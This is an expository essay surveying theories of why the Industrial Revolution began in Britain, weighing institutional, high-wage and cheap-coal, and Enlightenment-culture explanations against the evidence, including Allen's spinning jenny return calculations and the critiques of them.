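If English institutions developed gradually, something must have pushed them in a different direction from Spain's. Acemoglu, Johnson and Robinson (2005), in *The Rise of Europe*, think it was ocean trade. After 1500, merchants in Britain, France, the Netherlands, Spain and Portugal could trade with the Americas and sail around Africa to Asia, and they profited from colonies and slavery. Trade with the rest of the world came to less than 4% of western Europe's output before 1800, so these profits were too small to explain much of Europe's growth directly, but they made a few people very rich.

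Who got rich from trade depended on how much power the king already had. In Portugal the spice trade was a royal monopoly, and all spices had to pass through the Crown's India House in Lisbon. The English Parliament blocked many attempts to create such monopolies. As a result, much of the money went to merchants outside the royal circle, who wanted protection against the king and now had the means to get it. Dutch merchants helped pay for an army that grew from 20,000 men in 1588 to 77,000 in 1629 and held off Spain.

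Acemoglu and colleagues tested this on 24 European countries at eight dates between 1300 and 1850. They measured development mainly by the share of people living in towns of at least 5,000. In the five Atlantic countries this share rose from 10.1% in 1500 to 24.5% in 1850, while in the rest of western Europe it rose from 11.4% to 17%. Atlantic ports grew about 120% more than other cities by 1800. They had no advantage before 1600, and Mediterranean ports did no better than inland towns, so being a port doesn't seem to explain the growth by itself. Controlling for religion, wars, Roman heritage and distance from the equator changed the results little.

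They then scored the limits on each country's ruler in 1400 and 1500 from 1 (no limits) to 7 (others had at least as much power as the ruler). They estimated that between 1500 and 1800, the urban share of the population rose 15.7 percentage points more in an Atlantic country that began with a score of 3, like the Netherlands, than in one that began with a score of 1. Countries with the least constrained rulers gained little or nothing from the trade.

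The result for Atlantic trade is fairly convincing, partly because growth diverged only after the sea routes opened, but the result for institutions is much less certain. Only five countries traded heavily across the Atlantic, and only Britain and the Netherlands combined that trade with fairly constrained rulers, so anything else that set these two apart could produce the same pattern. Acemoglu and colleagues also had to score the early institutions themselves, mostly from a historical encyclopedia, though another set of scores gave similar results. Their population figures come from McEvedy and Jones, and Guinnane has documented the weaknesses of those estimates. Their analysis stops before industrialization, so it doesn't explain why the Dutch fell behind.

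In this account, wealth changed the institutions before they contributed to further growth. *The Political-Economic Foundations of Representative Government* (2019) similarly attributes the revolution of 1688 to the rise of commercial farming and of landowners who didn't depend on royal favor. If so, good institutions were partly a result of earlier growth, and whatever caused that growth, possibly including a larger population, deserves some of the credit for them.

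### Land law, guilds and patents

Secure property rights can still hinder growth. Many English landowners held their estates under family arrangements that stopped them from selling the land, mortgaging it or granting long leases. Villagers often had rights to graze animals on one another's fields, so one farmer could not easily change how he farmed. Nobody was likely to lose these rights, but they made it hard to open a mine or dig a canal.

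Parliament could override vetoes over the use of land by passing an act for a particular place. Estate acts freed a family's land for sale or lease, enclosure acts replaced shared rights with separate private farms, and other acts let companies build roads and canals and charge tolls. Parliament met every year after 1688 and passed many more such acts. Works in Progress' *The secret cause of the industrial revolution* therefore credits the Glorious Revolution with removing vetoes that had held back growth for centuries.

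North and Weingast credit the same event with adding vetoes. The two claims are compatible, because North and Weingast mean vetoes over the Crown, while the other claim concerns vetoes that neighbors and relatives held over the use of land. But they imply different theories. Enclosure made some property less secure in order to make land more productive. For example, it could make a landlord richer by ending a cottager's right to graze a cow. There was also less shared land left to enclose than people often suppose. Clark and Clark (2001), in *Common Rights to Land in England, 1475–1839*, estimate that common land made up only 27% of the total in 1600, and waste open to the landless poor 4%.

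Guilds could block new techniques more directly, since many controlled who could practice a trade and how. English guilds had been declining for about two centuries and had become mainly places for social networking, according to Palladium's *Institutional Reforms Built the British Empire* (2022). Their decline removed one obstacle, but workers could resist machines without a guild, as spinners did when they smashed Hargreaves's jennies in 1768. The government's attitude probably mattered more. In 1812 Parliament made it a capital crime to break textile machinery.

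Patents should be the best case for the institutional account because they reward invention itself, but most inventors evidently managed without them, though they may have been vital for a few expensive projects. An English law of 1624 banned most royal monopolies but let inventors hold one for fourteen years. In 1775 Parliament extended Watt's engine patent to 1800, which gave his partner Matthew Boulton a reason to put money into years of development. In cotton, however, Crompton never patented his mule, and Arkwright lost his carding patent in court in 1785. A patent for England alone cost around £100, several years' pay for a laborer. The economist Petra Moser found that only about 11% of the British exhibits at the Great Exhibition of 1851 had patents. The 1624 law was also well over a century old when the Industrial Revolution began, so it can't explain the timing by itself.

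### Monasteries and Napoleon

Comparing whole countries leaves too many possible explanations, so a better test is to compare places that differed in one institution for reasons unrelated to their prospects. Heldring, Robinson and Vollmer (2021), in *The Long-Run Impact of the Dissolution of the English Monasteries*, use Henry VIII's seizure of the monasteries, which owned up to 30% of England's landed wealth, as such a case. Monastic land had relatively few feudal restrictions on its use, but the monks couldn't sell it. After 1535 the Crown took the land and put it on the market, while older tenures persisted elsewhere.

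Parishes affected by the Dissolution later had more gentry, more innovation and higher yields in farming, a larger share of people working outside agriculture, and eventually more industry. An earlier version of the study, *Monks, Gents and Industrialists* (2015), also found more textile mills and more agricultural patent holders. Monks had chosen where to settle, and a site with good water or pasture might have done well without the Dissolution. Even so, this is among the better evidence that land markets affected where industry grew.

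This evidence fits awkwardly with the theory of secure property, though. The Dissolution was the largest confiscation in English history since the Norman Conquest. Bottomley adds that the Crown sold the land with military tenure attached, which exposed the buyers' heirs to wardship. The land did well even though a king had seized it and sold it on less secure terms than he could have offered. It apparently did well because people could now buy and sell it.

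Napoleon's occupation of parts of Germany provides another test. The French abolished guilds, feudal dues and the legal privileges of nobles there. They chose territory mainly for military reasons, not simply because it was about to prosper. In 2011 Acemoglu, Davide Cantoni, Johnson and Robinson reported that occupied areas then urbanized faster than others, especially after 1850. By that time Germans could buy or copy British machines, so the study is better evidence of how industry spreads than of how it starts. The reforms also weren't indispensable, since Saxony kept its guilds until 1861 and was still among the first German states to industrialize.

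### What an extra mind is worth

On the institutional account, most useful ideas go unused under bad rules, because the inventor can't raise money, expects to lose the profits or needs permission from a competitor. If only one idea in ten gets used, extra people add a tenth of what they could, and raising that share to two in ten has the same effect as doubling the population.

An extra mind can also do harm. Under the early Stuarts, an ambitious man could get rich by buying a monopoly or the custody of an orphan with land. More clever people competing for such favors would have made England poorer.

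But this argument also gives population a role. If ideas depend on both the number of people and the rules they live under, good rules will achieve little where there are few people. Clark's medieval England had secure property but grew slowly, which is hard to explain if secure property is enough for growth. It is easier to explain on Kremer's account, in which a world of around 360 million people should have advanced slowly however well England protected its landowners.

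Bad institutions in one country don't waste all its ideas, because ideas and people can leave. Denis Papin, a French Protestant, could not safely go home after Louis XIV outlawed Protestantism in 1685. In 1690 he published a design for a steam-driven piston from Germany. In 1712 Thomas Newcomen built a working piston engine in England, although nobody knows whether he had heard of Papin's design.

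## High wages and cheap energy

Newcomen's engine burned so much coal that it was rarely worth running far from a coal mine. According to Robert Allen's high-wage hypothesis, Britain's many coal mines do more than any law to explain why the engine succeeded there. Allen argues that labor was expensive and energy cheap in eighteenth-century Britain, so machines that replaced workers with capital and fuel became profitable there first.

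The hypothesis rests on an ordinary business calculation. A machine is worth buying if the wages it saves exceed its running and repair costs by enough to repay its price with a reasonable profit. It is worth inventing only if enough people will use it to justify the cost of developing it.

### The spinning jenny as an investment

Allen (2007), in *The Industrial Revolution in Miniature*, a paper he published in its final form in 2009, made this calculation for Hargreaves's jenny. The first buyers were women who spun part-time at home. A jenny with 24 spindles cost them about 70 shillings, or 840 pence, when a spinning wheel usually cost a shilling or less. He assumes that a typical spinner worked the equivalent of 100 full days a year and that the jenny tripled the amount she could spin in a day. For England in the 1780s, the sum goes like this:

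1. With a jenny, she spins the same amount of yarn in a third of the time, which saves her about 67 days a year.
2. A full day's spinning earned 6.25 pence, so those days are worth 417 pence. Repairs cost a tenth of the purchase price each year, or 84 pence, which leaves a gain of 333 pence.
3. The jenny lasts ten years. Spending 840 pence to gain 333 pence a year for ten years is as good as earning 38% a year on the money.

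Other investments paid around 15%, so the jenny was an excellent purchase in England. In France it returned only 2.5%, because a jenny there cost as much as a spinner earned in 311 full days, compared with 134 in England, and repairs also cost more days' earnings. For India he had neither jenny prices nor women's wages, so he estimated both from other prices and got a return of −5.2%, so the buyer would never have recovered her money.

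The French knew about the jenny. In 1771 John Holker, an English exile who served as a French inspector of manufactures, sent his son to Lancashire to get one, and the government promoted copies. By 1790 France had only about 900 jennies, nearly all in factories with state aid, while Britain reportedly had 20,070 in 1788.

In *Explaining the First Industrial Revolution*, Crafts (2010) repeated the calculation with other wages and prices. The table gives the yearly return on a jenny bought at the English or the French price.

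| Spinner's full-day wage | Jenny at the English price (840 pence) | Jenny at the French price (1,450 pence) |
|---|---|---|
| 9.4 pence (Philadelphia) | 64% | 31% |
| 6.25 pence (England) | 38% | 13.5% |
| 4.66 pence (France) | 24% | 2.5% |
| 3.75 pence | 15% | −5% |

A French spinner would have earned a good return on a jenny at the English price, while an English spinner would have earned just under 15% at the French price. The cost of the machine therefore mattered as much as the wage. But that cost is one of the weakest numbers in the calculation. Allen had no price for a 24-spindle jenny in either country, so he halved the price of a larger workshop model.

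The assumed working hours are also doubtful. If French women spun for half of each day on 300 days a year, their return on the jenny rises to 18%. Gragnolati, Moschella and Pugliese (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny and the Industrial Revolution*, pointed out that the woman in the original calculation buys an expensive machine and then uses it only 33 days a year. If she instead keeps working 100 days and sells three times as much yarn, the return is 139% in England and 53.5% in France, and the calculation no longer explains why the French failed to adopt the jenny.

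Allen (2011), in *The Spinning Jenny*, answered that spinners aimed for a certain income and would stop when they reached it. This is hard to believe of people as poor as most spinners. His better reply was that someone had to clean and comb the extra cotton before a jenny could spin it. Allen's *Spinning their Wheels* (2018) estimates that this took about a day per pound, as long as spinning by hand. Tripling the speed of spinning alone therefore cut the total labor in a pound of yarn by only about a third. When he allowed for this in a new version of the model, the jenny was again profitable in England but not in France.

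Even if the jenny was profitable only in England, it would have been profitable there long before Hargreaves invented it. Crafts infers from Allen's own data that this was true from about 1650. Allen (2013), in *The High Wage Economy and the Industrial Revolution*, used estimates of spinners' earnings to argue for a later date. He puts the return below 3% until 1700, when it jumped to 20%, and at about 33% by the middle of the eighteenth century. He argues that the growing wool industry had bid up spinners' pay, since it needed the labor of 18% of adult women in 1500 and 62% in 1770. But even on these figures, a jenny would have been profitable for more than sixty years before anyone built a successful one.

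### The cost of inventing it

The idea behind the jenny was simple. Hargreaves, an illiterate weaver, is said to have thought of it when he saw a spinning wheel fall on its side and keep turning. He took about three years to make it work, supported by Robert Peel, a small farmer and cloth merchant. Allen estimates that the whole project cost at most £500. Other machines were much more expensive to develop. One of Arkwright's backers said in 1774 that they had spent £13,000, and John Wyatt and Lewis Paul reportedly lost at least £50,000 in the 1740s on a roller-spinning machine that failed.

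Suppose Hargreaves could have collected 5 shillings for every jenny in use. He would have needed 2,000 jennies to recover £500. The 20,070 jennies in Britain would have brought him about £5,000, and the 900 in France only £225. (In fact he earned little from the jenny, because he had sold some before he patented it and his lawyer told him he would lose in court.)

Development costs therefore make the size of the market important. A design is non-rival, so its inventor pays to develop it once, however many people use it. A larger population helps here by providing more customers, rather than more inventors as in Kremer's model. The Dutch Republic had wages as high as England's but no cotton industry, and so no market for a jenny. Philadelphia's wages were higher still. Crafts calculates that a jenny would have returned 29.5% there even at the high American price, and suggests that the market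 was too small for anyone to invent it.

A large market was not enough to produce the spinning jenny either. Bengal spun about 85 million pounds of cotton a year in the mid-eighteenth century, while Britain imported only about 3 million. If the number of potential users had determined where the jenny was invented, somebody in Bengal should have invented it. In 1786 France imported 11 million pounds of cotton and Britain 18 million, a difference far too small to explain why Britain had twenty times as many jennies.

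In a working paper, Gragnolati and colleagues consider wages and market size together. They argue that a labor-saving machine paid only if sales grew enough to cover its upfront cost, and that for some time only England had a large enough market. In 2016, the economic history blogger Pseudoerasmus noted in *Random thoughts on critiques of Allen's theory of the Industrial Revolution* that none of Allen's critics had asked how large the wage gap between Britain and France had to be, given their different market sizes. Without that number, nobody can say how much of Britain's lead came from wages.

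Joel Mokyr makes a more basic objection, which Crafts summarizes. Firms want to cut every cost, not just the highest. Only about a fifth of inventions patented in the late eighteenth century were meant to save labor. Prices may also steer inventors toward one kind of machine without making them invent more. Crafts thinks theory supports Allen more than Mokyr allows, because scarce labor can increase total invention when machines take over tasks people used to do. But he finds the claim that high wages and cheap coal were the key to the Industrial Revolution "a bit too bold", not least because coal had nothing to do with the breakthroughs in cotton spinning.

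### Coal

Coal mattered a great deal for the steam engine. Suppose an early engine burned three tons a day to drain a mine, and horses could do the same work for 30 shillings a day. At the pithead, with coal at 4 shillings a ton, the engine's fuel cost 12 shillings a day and the owner saved money. If carts and ships raised the price to 20 shillings a ton, the fuel cost 60 shillings and horses were cheaper. A colliery could also burn small coal that it couldn't sell. Early engines therefore worked mainly at coal mines, and because Britain had so many deep, wet mines, an inventor could expect plenty of customers. Belgium had coal too, but Allen thinks its coal industry was too small to justify developing the engine.

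In Allen's theory, a new machine at first uses a lot of whatever is cheap where its inventor lives. Later improvements reduce its use of all inputs, until it becomes profitable in other countries and the first country loses its advantage. The steam engine fits the broad pattern, since Watt and his successors cut its fuel use until it was profitable where coal was expensive. But Crafts notes that improvements to steam engines saved mainly fuel and improvements to cotton machinery saved mainly labor, so the savings were less balanced across inputs than the theory implies.

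The historian E. A. Wrigley gave coal a larger role. Before coal, nearly everything people used came from plants, and plants need land. Fields fed workers and their horses, sheep supplied wool, and woods supplied building timber and the charcoal for smelting iron. A country that wanted more iron had to grow more trees, which left less land for food. Coal freed industry from this limit by letting it use energy that plants had stored millions of years before.

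An acre of managed woodland yields about as much heat in a year as a ton of coal. Britain mined about 15 million tons of coal in 1800, so replacing it with wood would have taken 15 million acres, more than a quarter of the island. By 1850 it mined over 60 million tons, and replacing that would have taken more land than all of Britain. In the Malthusian formula, coal works like an increase in X, the amount of land. A single increase would do no lasting good, since population would catch up as it did after the better plough. But British coal output quadrupled in those fifty years while the population only doubled. Kenneth Pomeranz extends this argument to include the land that Europeans used in their colonies.

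Wrigley's argument explains well why a shortage of land didn't stop British growth, but less well why that growth began. Londoners had been burning coal on a large scale since the sixteenth century. Steam power also added almost nothing to British growth before 1830, but estimates of its contribution leave out the heat that most coal was burned to supply, for homes and for making bricks, glass and iron.

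### What spinners earned

If British labor wasn't expensive, half of Allen's explanation fails. The historians Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider built the first long series of hand spinners' earnings from account books, other records and the writings of social commentators. According to Pseudoerasmus, they found that spinners earned about 4 pence a day, whereas Allen assumed 8 pence for a full day's work in the mid-eighteenth century. His figure of 6.25 pence is for the 1780s, when machines may already have been driving earnings down. At 4 pence a day, the original jenny calculation gives a return of about 17%, barely enough to make the machine worth buying.

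Allen replied in a 2018 paper, published in final form in 2020, that the new records provide little evidence about the cost of labor. Many came from workhouses, charities and spinning schools, where the spinners were poor or still learning to spin. Others show what a woman earned between collecting the wool and returning the yarn, but not how many hours she worked. In the 1750s, recorded earnings ranged from 0.2 to 16 pence a day. Allen had always assumed that most women spun for 40% of the time, which would earn them 3.2 pence a day if full-time work paid 8 pence, so he took the low earnings as support for his model. He also denied that cheap labor could have encouraged the jenny, because the machine replaced women at spinning wheels with women at jennies and so saved less money when their earnings were lower.

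Humphries and Schneider, in *Losing the Thread*, responded with 1,726 new observations and found the same result. They see no reason why poor women would choose to work less than half the time. Many spun full-time when they could get fiber and did other work when they couldn't, so many of the recorded earnings are for full days. The workhouse spinners were also a normal part of the workforce, since cloth merchants bought yarn from workhouses.

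Both sides used the same footnote in Richard Guest's 1823 history of cotton, which puts the cost of spinning a pound of cotton in 1760 at 9 pence. Allen assumed that a spinner earned a maidservant's daily wage of about 8 pence, and concluded that she could spin almost a pound a day. Humphries and Schneider noticed that Guest also says three adults took 14 days to prepare and spin 12 pounds. If half their labor went on spinning, each spinner made only 0.57 pounds a day and, at 9 pence a pound, earned about 5 pence. Their reading is better because it derives the wage from Guest's account of the work instead of assuming it.

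But slow spinners can be poor and still be expensive to employ. A merchant who paid 9 pence for a pound of yarn paid the same whether it took the spinner one day or two. This makes the price per pound a better guide than daily earnings to why a merchant would want a machine. Humphries and Schneider, who make the same point about slow spinners, found no rise in that price around 1760. Allen once reported that earnings peaked at 12 pence a day in the early 1770s, just as the new machines appeared, but he later dropped this figure and did not explain why. Without it, his series is flat from 1750 to 1779.

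Humphries and Schneider (2019) suggest in *Wages at the Wheel* that merchants could get more yarn without paying more for it by looking for spinners in more distant villages. In Suffolk, merchants also met once a year to agree on what to pay. This evidence seriously weakens the claim that rising wages explain the timing of the jenny. It weakens the comparison with France less, because nobody has collected similar records of what French merchants paid. Also, few of the English records concern cotton in Lancashire, where Hargreaves lived and where a local shortage of spinners could have raised costs.

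### Builders' wages and productive workers

Allen's wider claim that English wages were high relies heavily on the pay of building workers, especially in London. Stephenson (2016), in *Real contracts and mistaken wages*, traced the pay figures to contractors' bills. A contractor charged the customer a daily rate for each man, paid the man less and kept the difference. She estimates that actual wages were 20 to 30% below the accepted figures.

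Allen thinks that Stephenson's evidence justifies lowering the wage estimates by at most 8% for craftsmen and 17% for laborers, and that many builders earned more than the daily rate because their employers paid them by the job. He adds in *Real wages once more* (2019) that no reasonable correction would change England's position relative to the rest of the world. Stephenson disagrees, and concludes in *Mistaken wages* (2019) that English wages were no higher than those elsewhere in Europe.

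She is surely right that a contractor's bill is not a wage. But correcting the London figures alone doesn't remove the gap. By Pseudoerasmus's account, her correction raises the estimate of Parisian real wages for 1750 to 1775 from about 50% of London's to about 62%. The size of the remaining gap depends on how far historians should also raise the continental figures, which is still in dispute. A customer choosing between a machine and hired men would also have counted the contractor's margin as part of the cost of the men.

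Allen points to other signs that ordinary English people lived fairly well. Wheat, the expensive grain, rose from 20% of English bread in 1688 to 62.5% in 1764, and Englishmen were taller than most Europeans. But better-fed workers can usually do more work. Suppose an English laborer earns 12 pence a day and digs three yards of ditch, while a French laborer earns 8 pence and digs two. The Englishman earns 50% more, but a yard of ditch costs 4 pence in both countries, so a digging machine would save an English employer no more per yard than a French employer. The economic historians Morgan Kelly, Joel Mokyr and Cormac Ó Gráda raised this objection in 2014, and Pseudoerasmus thinks Allen largely dismisses it.

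For spinning he has a partial answer. He cites a French source for an output of a pound a day, the same as he assumes for England. If that is right, English yarn did cost more to spin, but Humphries and Schneider complain that nobody knows where the French figure came from. The geography of industry also fits his argument poorly. Italians mechanized part of silk-making before 1700 without unusually high wages, Scotland industrialized almost as early as England despite paying less, and within England industry grew mostly in counties where wages had been low.

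### If only energy was cheap

Suppose British labor cost no more than French labor for the same work, and only coal was cheap. Britain would still have been the best place to develop steam pumps and to make iron with coke, and Wrigley's argument would be unaffected. But cotton would be much harder to explain, because women turned the first jennies by hand and Arkwright's early mills ran on horses and water. Cheap energy alone therefore explains the age of railways better than it explains the first decades of the Industrial Revolution.

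Allen could still explain cotton if machines were cheaper in Britain, because a jenny bought at the English price would have returned 24% even at French wages. But the explanation would then depend partly on why British machines were cheap. Low interest rates, cheap materials and skilled craftsmen may have helped.

### Ideas that don't pay

Allen argues that clever people are common enough, but most of their ideas come to nothing because using them isn't profitable at prevailing prices. Someone in thirteenth-century China invented a machine for spinning hemp, but people eventually stopped using it. In the eighteenth century, the French government paid for an automatic loom and a steam-powered tractor, but neither was used commercially. If the estimates for India are right, more inventors in Bengal could have designed spinning jennies without making anyone richer.

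A larger population makes a bigger market, which helps repay the cost of an invention. But when land is fixed, it also lowers wages, which makes labor-saving machines less worthwhile. Kremer assumes that research productivity doesn't vary systematically with population. If Allen is right, this assumption fails wherever crowding makes labor cheap.

High wages alone can't explain the Industrial Revolution, though. English laborers were also well paid after the Black Death, but no one invented the spinning jenny then. According to Crafts, Allen accepts that the supply of inventors may explain why the Industrial Revolution came around 1800 rather than 1400. By 1800 far more people in Britain could read and do arithmetic, and their culture had changed.

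## Enlightenment culture and useful knowledge

Joel Mokyr, the economic historian who won half of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, thinks a change in culture mattered most. He argues that by 1750 many educated Europeans believed that people could become richer by studying nature, and had found good ways to share what they learned. He calls this belief the Industrial Enlightenment. It was part of the Enlightenment, the eighteenth-century movement that put reason and evidence above tradition.

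### Knowing how and knowing why

*The Intellectual Origins of Modern Economic Growth* (Mokyr 2005) starts from what Mokyr calls useful knowledge, which has two parts. Prescriptive knowledge is knowing how to do something, such as make steel or build a pump. Propositional knowledge is knowing how nature behaves. It includes scientific theories and also facts nobody can yet explain, such as which fertilizer suits which soil.

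People can use a technique for centuries without knowing why it works, as brewers did before anyone understood yeast, but they then have to improve it by trial and error. Suppose an ironmaster can change ten features of his furnace, each with three possible settings. Testing all 59,049 combinations at one a week would take him more than 1,100 years. If he learns that only three of the features matter, he has 27 combinations to test and can finish in about six months. Real ironmasters searched less blindly than this. People who understood why things worked also knew which projects to abandon, such as perpetual motion machines.

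Practice improves theory in turn, often by supplying better instruments. In the 1840s the Hungarian doctor Ignaz Semmelweis found that fewer mothers died in childbirth when doctors washed their hands. He couldn't explain why, and many doctors ignored him. Better microscopes later helped scientists show that bacteria cause disease, which gave doctors a reason to wash their hands.

Mokyr argues that without this exchange between theory and practice, eighteenth-century inventions would have led to a few decades of improvements and then "fizzled out". One of his own examples suggests that improvement could last longer. The real price of English watches fell by 1.3% a year from 1685 to 1810, or about four fifths in all, mainly because watchmakers divided the work more finely and got better with practice. His claim is more convincing for new kinds of machine than for cheaper versions of old ones.

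### The weight of air

Mokyr's best example is the steam engine. His Nobel lecture, *The Past and Future of Innovation* (2025), traces it back to experiments on air.

1. Suction pumps could not raise water more than about 10 meters. In 1643 the Italian Evangelista Torricelli filled a glass tube with mercury and stood it upside down in a dish. The mercury dropped until the column was about 76 centimeters high. He concluded that the weight of the air pressing on the dish held the column up. Mercury is nearly 14 times as dense as water, so the same weight of air can hold up about 10 meters of water.
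2. Otto von Guericke, a German, then built the first vacuum pump. He used it to show that when the air is removed from one side of a piston, the air on the other side pushes it with great force.
3. Denis Papin realized that steam could replace the vacuum pump. Steam takes up more than a thousand times as much space as the water it came from, so cooling the steam in a closed cylinder leaves the cylinder almost empty.
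4. Thomas Newcomen used this effect in his engine of 1712. Air presses on every square inch with a force of about 15 pounds, so a perfect vacuum under a piston 21 inches wide would let the air push it down with a force of about 5,000 pounds. Real engines achieved much less, but enough to drain a mine.

The engine then contributed to science. In 1824 the French engineer Sadi Carnot tried to work out the most power an engine could get from a given amount of heat. His answer became a foundation of thermodynamics, which later engineers used to design better engines.

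Even if Newcomen had never heard of Papin's design, he could have learned the principle from Thomas Savery's pump, which also worked by condensing steam. Savery had patented the pump in 1698 and published a book about it. The link between science and Watt's engine is less direct than it appears. Watt was a friend of Joseph Black, the chemist who discovered that steam holds a great deal of latent heat. Watt denied that this discovery had given him the idea for his engine, but said that Black had taught him how to reason and experiment.

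### Bacon's program

Mokyr traces the Industrial Enlightenment to Francis Bacon, an English lawyer and statesman who died in 1626. Bacon thought the purpose of knowledge was to improve human life. He imagined a research academy where some would collect facts and do experiments, and others would work out general laws from the results. The founders of the Royal Society, which began meeting in London in 1660, took him as their model.

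Much of the work that followed was what Mokyr calls "counting, classifying, cataloguing". Researchers measured heat, electricity and the properties of materials long before they could explain them. Some of this work was immediately useful. In 1735 the Scottish mathematician Colin MacLaurin worked out how to measure the molasses in irregular barrels, and gave customs officers simple tables that they used for many years. But Mokyr concedes that many of scholars' answers to manufacturers were useless or wrong, and that scholars often exaggerated their usefulness to attract patrons. The historian John Harris argued that relying on scientists was one reason French steelmaking fell behind.

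A discovery also has to reach someone who can use it. Mokyr uses the term "access cost" for what it takes to get knowledge from someone else, which includes finding out that the knowledge exists, finding the person who has it, learning it from them and checking that it is right. In 1828 James Neilson found that blowing hot air instead of cold into a blast furnace saved fuel. He had learned of the French chemist Joseph Gay-Lussac's measurements of how much gases expand when heated, and he used laboratory experiments to persuade Scottish ironmasters to try his method. A century earlier, he would probably have found such information much harder to get.

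Printing made knowledge easier to obtain, but Mokyr points out that if printing had been enough, the Industrial Revolution might have happened in the sixteenth century. Faster mail, standard measures and better technical drawings helped too. So did craftsmen who traveled from town to town and taught skills that nobody could learn from a book.

Scholars also needed a reason to share their discoveries. In the Republic of Letters, a network of scholars who wrote to one another across Europe, credit for a discovery usually went to whoever published it first. A good reputation could bring a pension or a job at a court or university, so a scholar who kept a discovery secret risked losing both the credit and the income. Publication also let other people check results and build on them. Mokyr adds that no single authority could decide which ideas were acceptable, partly because thinkers could escape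 a censor by crossing a border.

### Artisans who made designs work

None of this explains why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, since the Republic of Letters covered much of Europe and France's scientists were at least as good as Britain's. Mokyr (2021) accepts this in *‘The Holy Land of Industrialism’* and credits Britain's skilled artisans instead. The French Academy of Sciences published about 80 volumes on industrial techniques, but Britain had more people who could build and repair the machines. Watt complained that the smith's work was always the main obstacle to putting up engines. His engine needed a cylinder that fitted its piston closely, and he got one only after the ironmaster John Wilkinson invented a better boring machine in 1774.

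Chlorine bleaching drew on both kinds of skill. The French chemist Claude Berthollet discovered that chlorine could whiten cloth. Watt and Boulton brought the method back from a visit to France in the winter of 1786–87. Scottish chemists then spent about fourteen years making it practical, and Charles Tennant built a vast chemical works in Glasgow to exploit it.

The movement of workers is the best evidence that British artisans were better. British textile experts were moving to France after 1714, well before the Industrial Revolution, and British mechanics later set up mills and ironworks from Belgium to Silesia. Industrial spies mostly traveled to Britain.

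Mokyr also suggests that Britain's advantage lay more in applying inventions than in making them, since it produced only 44% of the major inventions between 1750 and 1825. But Britain had well under a tenth of Europe's people, so it was also far ahead in inventions per person.

Mokyr emphasizes apprenticeship in explaining why these artisans were so good. In much of Europe guilds enforced the contracts between masters and apprentices, while in Britain reputation and local arbitration usually did. Skilled workers' pay hardly rose relative to that of other workers after 1750, which suggests the system trained enough people to meet the growing demand. He also mentions good food, a middle class that bought clocks and instruments, and the hard engineering problems of coal mining. These explanations overlap with Allen's and with the institutional account, so the artisans' skill is not a purely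 cultural cause.

### Inventors without science

Many of the best-known inventors, including Hargreaves, knew little science. Joseph Black described Henry Cort, the inventor of puddling, as a "plain Englishman, without Science". Ó Gráda (2016) notes in *Did Science Cause the Industrial Revolution?* that scholars who think artisans made the key inventions tend to focus on textiles, while those who think science was essential tend to focus on steam power. Each group may be right about its own industry.

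Mokyr accepts that science contributed little directly to most important inventions before 1800. He replies that artisans picked up scientific habits, such as careful measurement, at second hand, and that science became much more important in the nineteenth century. The first reply is plausible for Watt but hard to test for most artisans, who left few records of how they thought. The second is stronger, and it fits Crafts's figures, in which British productivity grew more than twice as fast after 1831 as in the previous fifty years. But it means science explains much better why growth lasted than why it began.

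The Nobel committee's background paper, *From stagnation to sustained growth*, also presents Mokyr's work mainly as an explanation of why growth lasted. It lists three requirements: a continual flow of useful knowledge, people with the practical and commercial skills to use it, and a society open to change. Openness is necessary because new techniques hurt people who depend on old ones, and those people may try to block the new techniques. The committee thinks the British Parliament helped by giving rival interests a place to compromise.

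The prize citation credits Mokyr with having "identified the prerequisites for sustained growth". That is a strong claim given the evidence, since the background paper supports it with historical examples and does not measure how much each prerequisite contributed. Conversable Economist's *A Nobel for the Economics of Technology* (2025) calls the winners fully deserving but argues that the committee overstated how well economists understand growth. Economists still can't say, for instance, which policies would reliably raise a rich country's growth rate by half a percentage point.

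### Respect for merchants and inventors

Deirdre McCloskey also thinks culture caused the Industrial Revolution, but she emphasizes a change in attitudes toward commerce and invention. In *Bourgeois Dignity* (2010) and *Bourgeois Equality* (2016), she argues that for most of history, people admired nobles, soldiers and saints and looked down on anyone who made money by trade. In the seventeenth century the Dutch, and then the British, began to speak of merchants and inventors with respect and to leave them free to try new things, and many more people then did so.

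Her evidence comes mostly from plays, novels, sermons and changes in the meanings of words. In Shakespeare's time, "honest" often meant honorable, as a nobleman was supposed to be. By the eighteenth century it usually meant truthful and reliable, which are the virtues of a good shopkeeper.

McCloskey and Mokyr disagree about who had to change. Mokyr thinks it was a small group of scientists, engineers and skilled artisans. He guesses that the artisans made up about 2% of British workers and that intellectuals were fewer still. In McCloskey's theory, the opinions of neighbors, customers and officials matter too, because these people decide whether to admire or shun an inventor. They also disagree about science, which McCloskey thinks did little for growth until late in the nineteenth century. They agree on some things, though. Mokyr believes that British merchants' concern for their reputations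 made it easier to do business with strangers.

McCloskey's theory fits the spinning jenny better, since the jenny needed no science. But the attacks on Hargreaves's jennies show that respect for inventors was far from universal. The Dutch case weakens her theory more, because the Dutch had honored merchants for well over a century by 1760 and grown rich, yet they industrialized late. Respect for trade was therefore not enough to bring about early industrialization, though it may still have been necessary.

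### Subscribers to an encyclopedia

Squicciarini and Voigtländer (2014), in *Human Capital and Industrialization*, tested whether a small educated elite affected growth in France. They used subscriptions to the *Encyclopédie*, the reference work edited by Denis Diderot and Jean d'Alembert, which described crafts and machines as well as sciences. One publisher of a cheaper edition, printed between 1777 and 1780, secretly kept a list of all 8,011 subscriptions, including 7,081 in France. Squicciarini and Voigtländer compared subscriptions per capita in almost 200 French towns with the towns' growth between 1400 and 1850.

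Towns with more subscribers grew faster after 1750, when French industry began to expand, but hardly any faster before. The coefficient linking subscriptions to growth rose from 0.037 to 0.218, so the same difference in subscriptions went with almost six times as much extra growth. Literacy did not predict growth. Among more than 14,000 firms in 1837, those in places with more subscribers were more productive in industries with many new inventions, but not in older industries.

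Subscribers tended to be well off, so Squicciarini and Voigtländer checked whether wealth mattered more than knowledge. They counted noble families and found that towns with many of them grew faster only if they also had many subscribers. General book sales made no difference to growth, which suggests that an interest in science and technology mattered more than a taste for reading.

The timing of the list is a bigger problem, because it dates from almost thirty years after the start of the period in which it is supposed to predict growth. Some towns may have had more subscribers because they were already growing. Squicciarini and Voigtländer reply that these towns had educated elites long before. Places with early scientific societies, or with many Protestants in 1670, later had more subscribers. Growth is therefore unlikely to explain the whole result.

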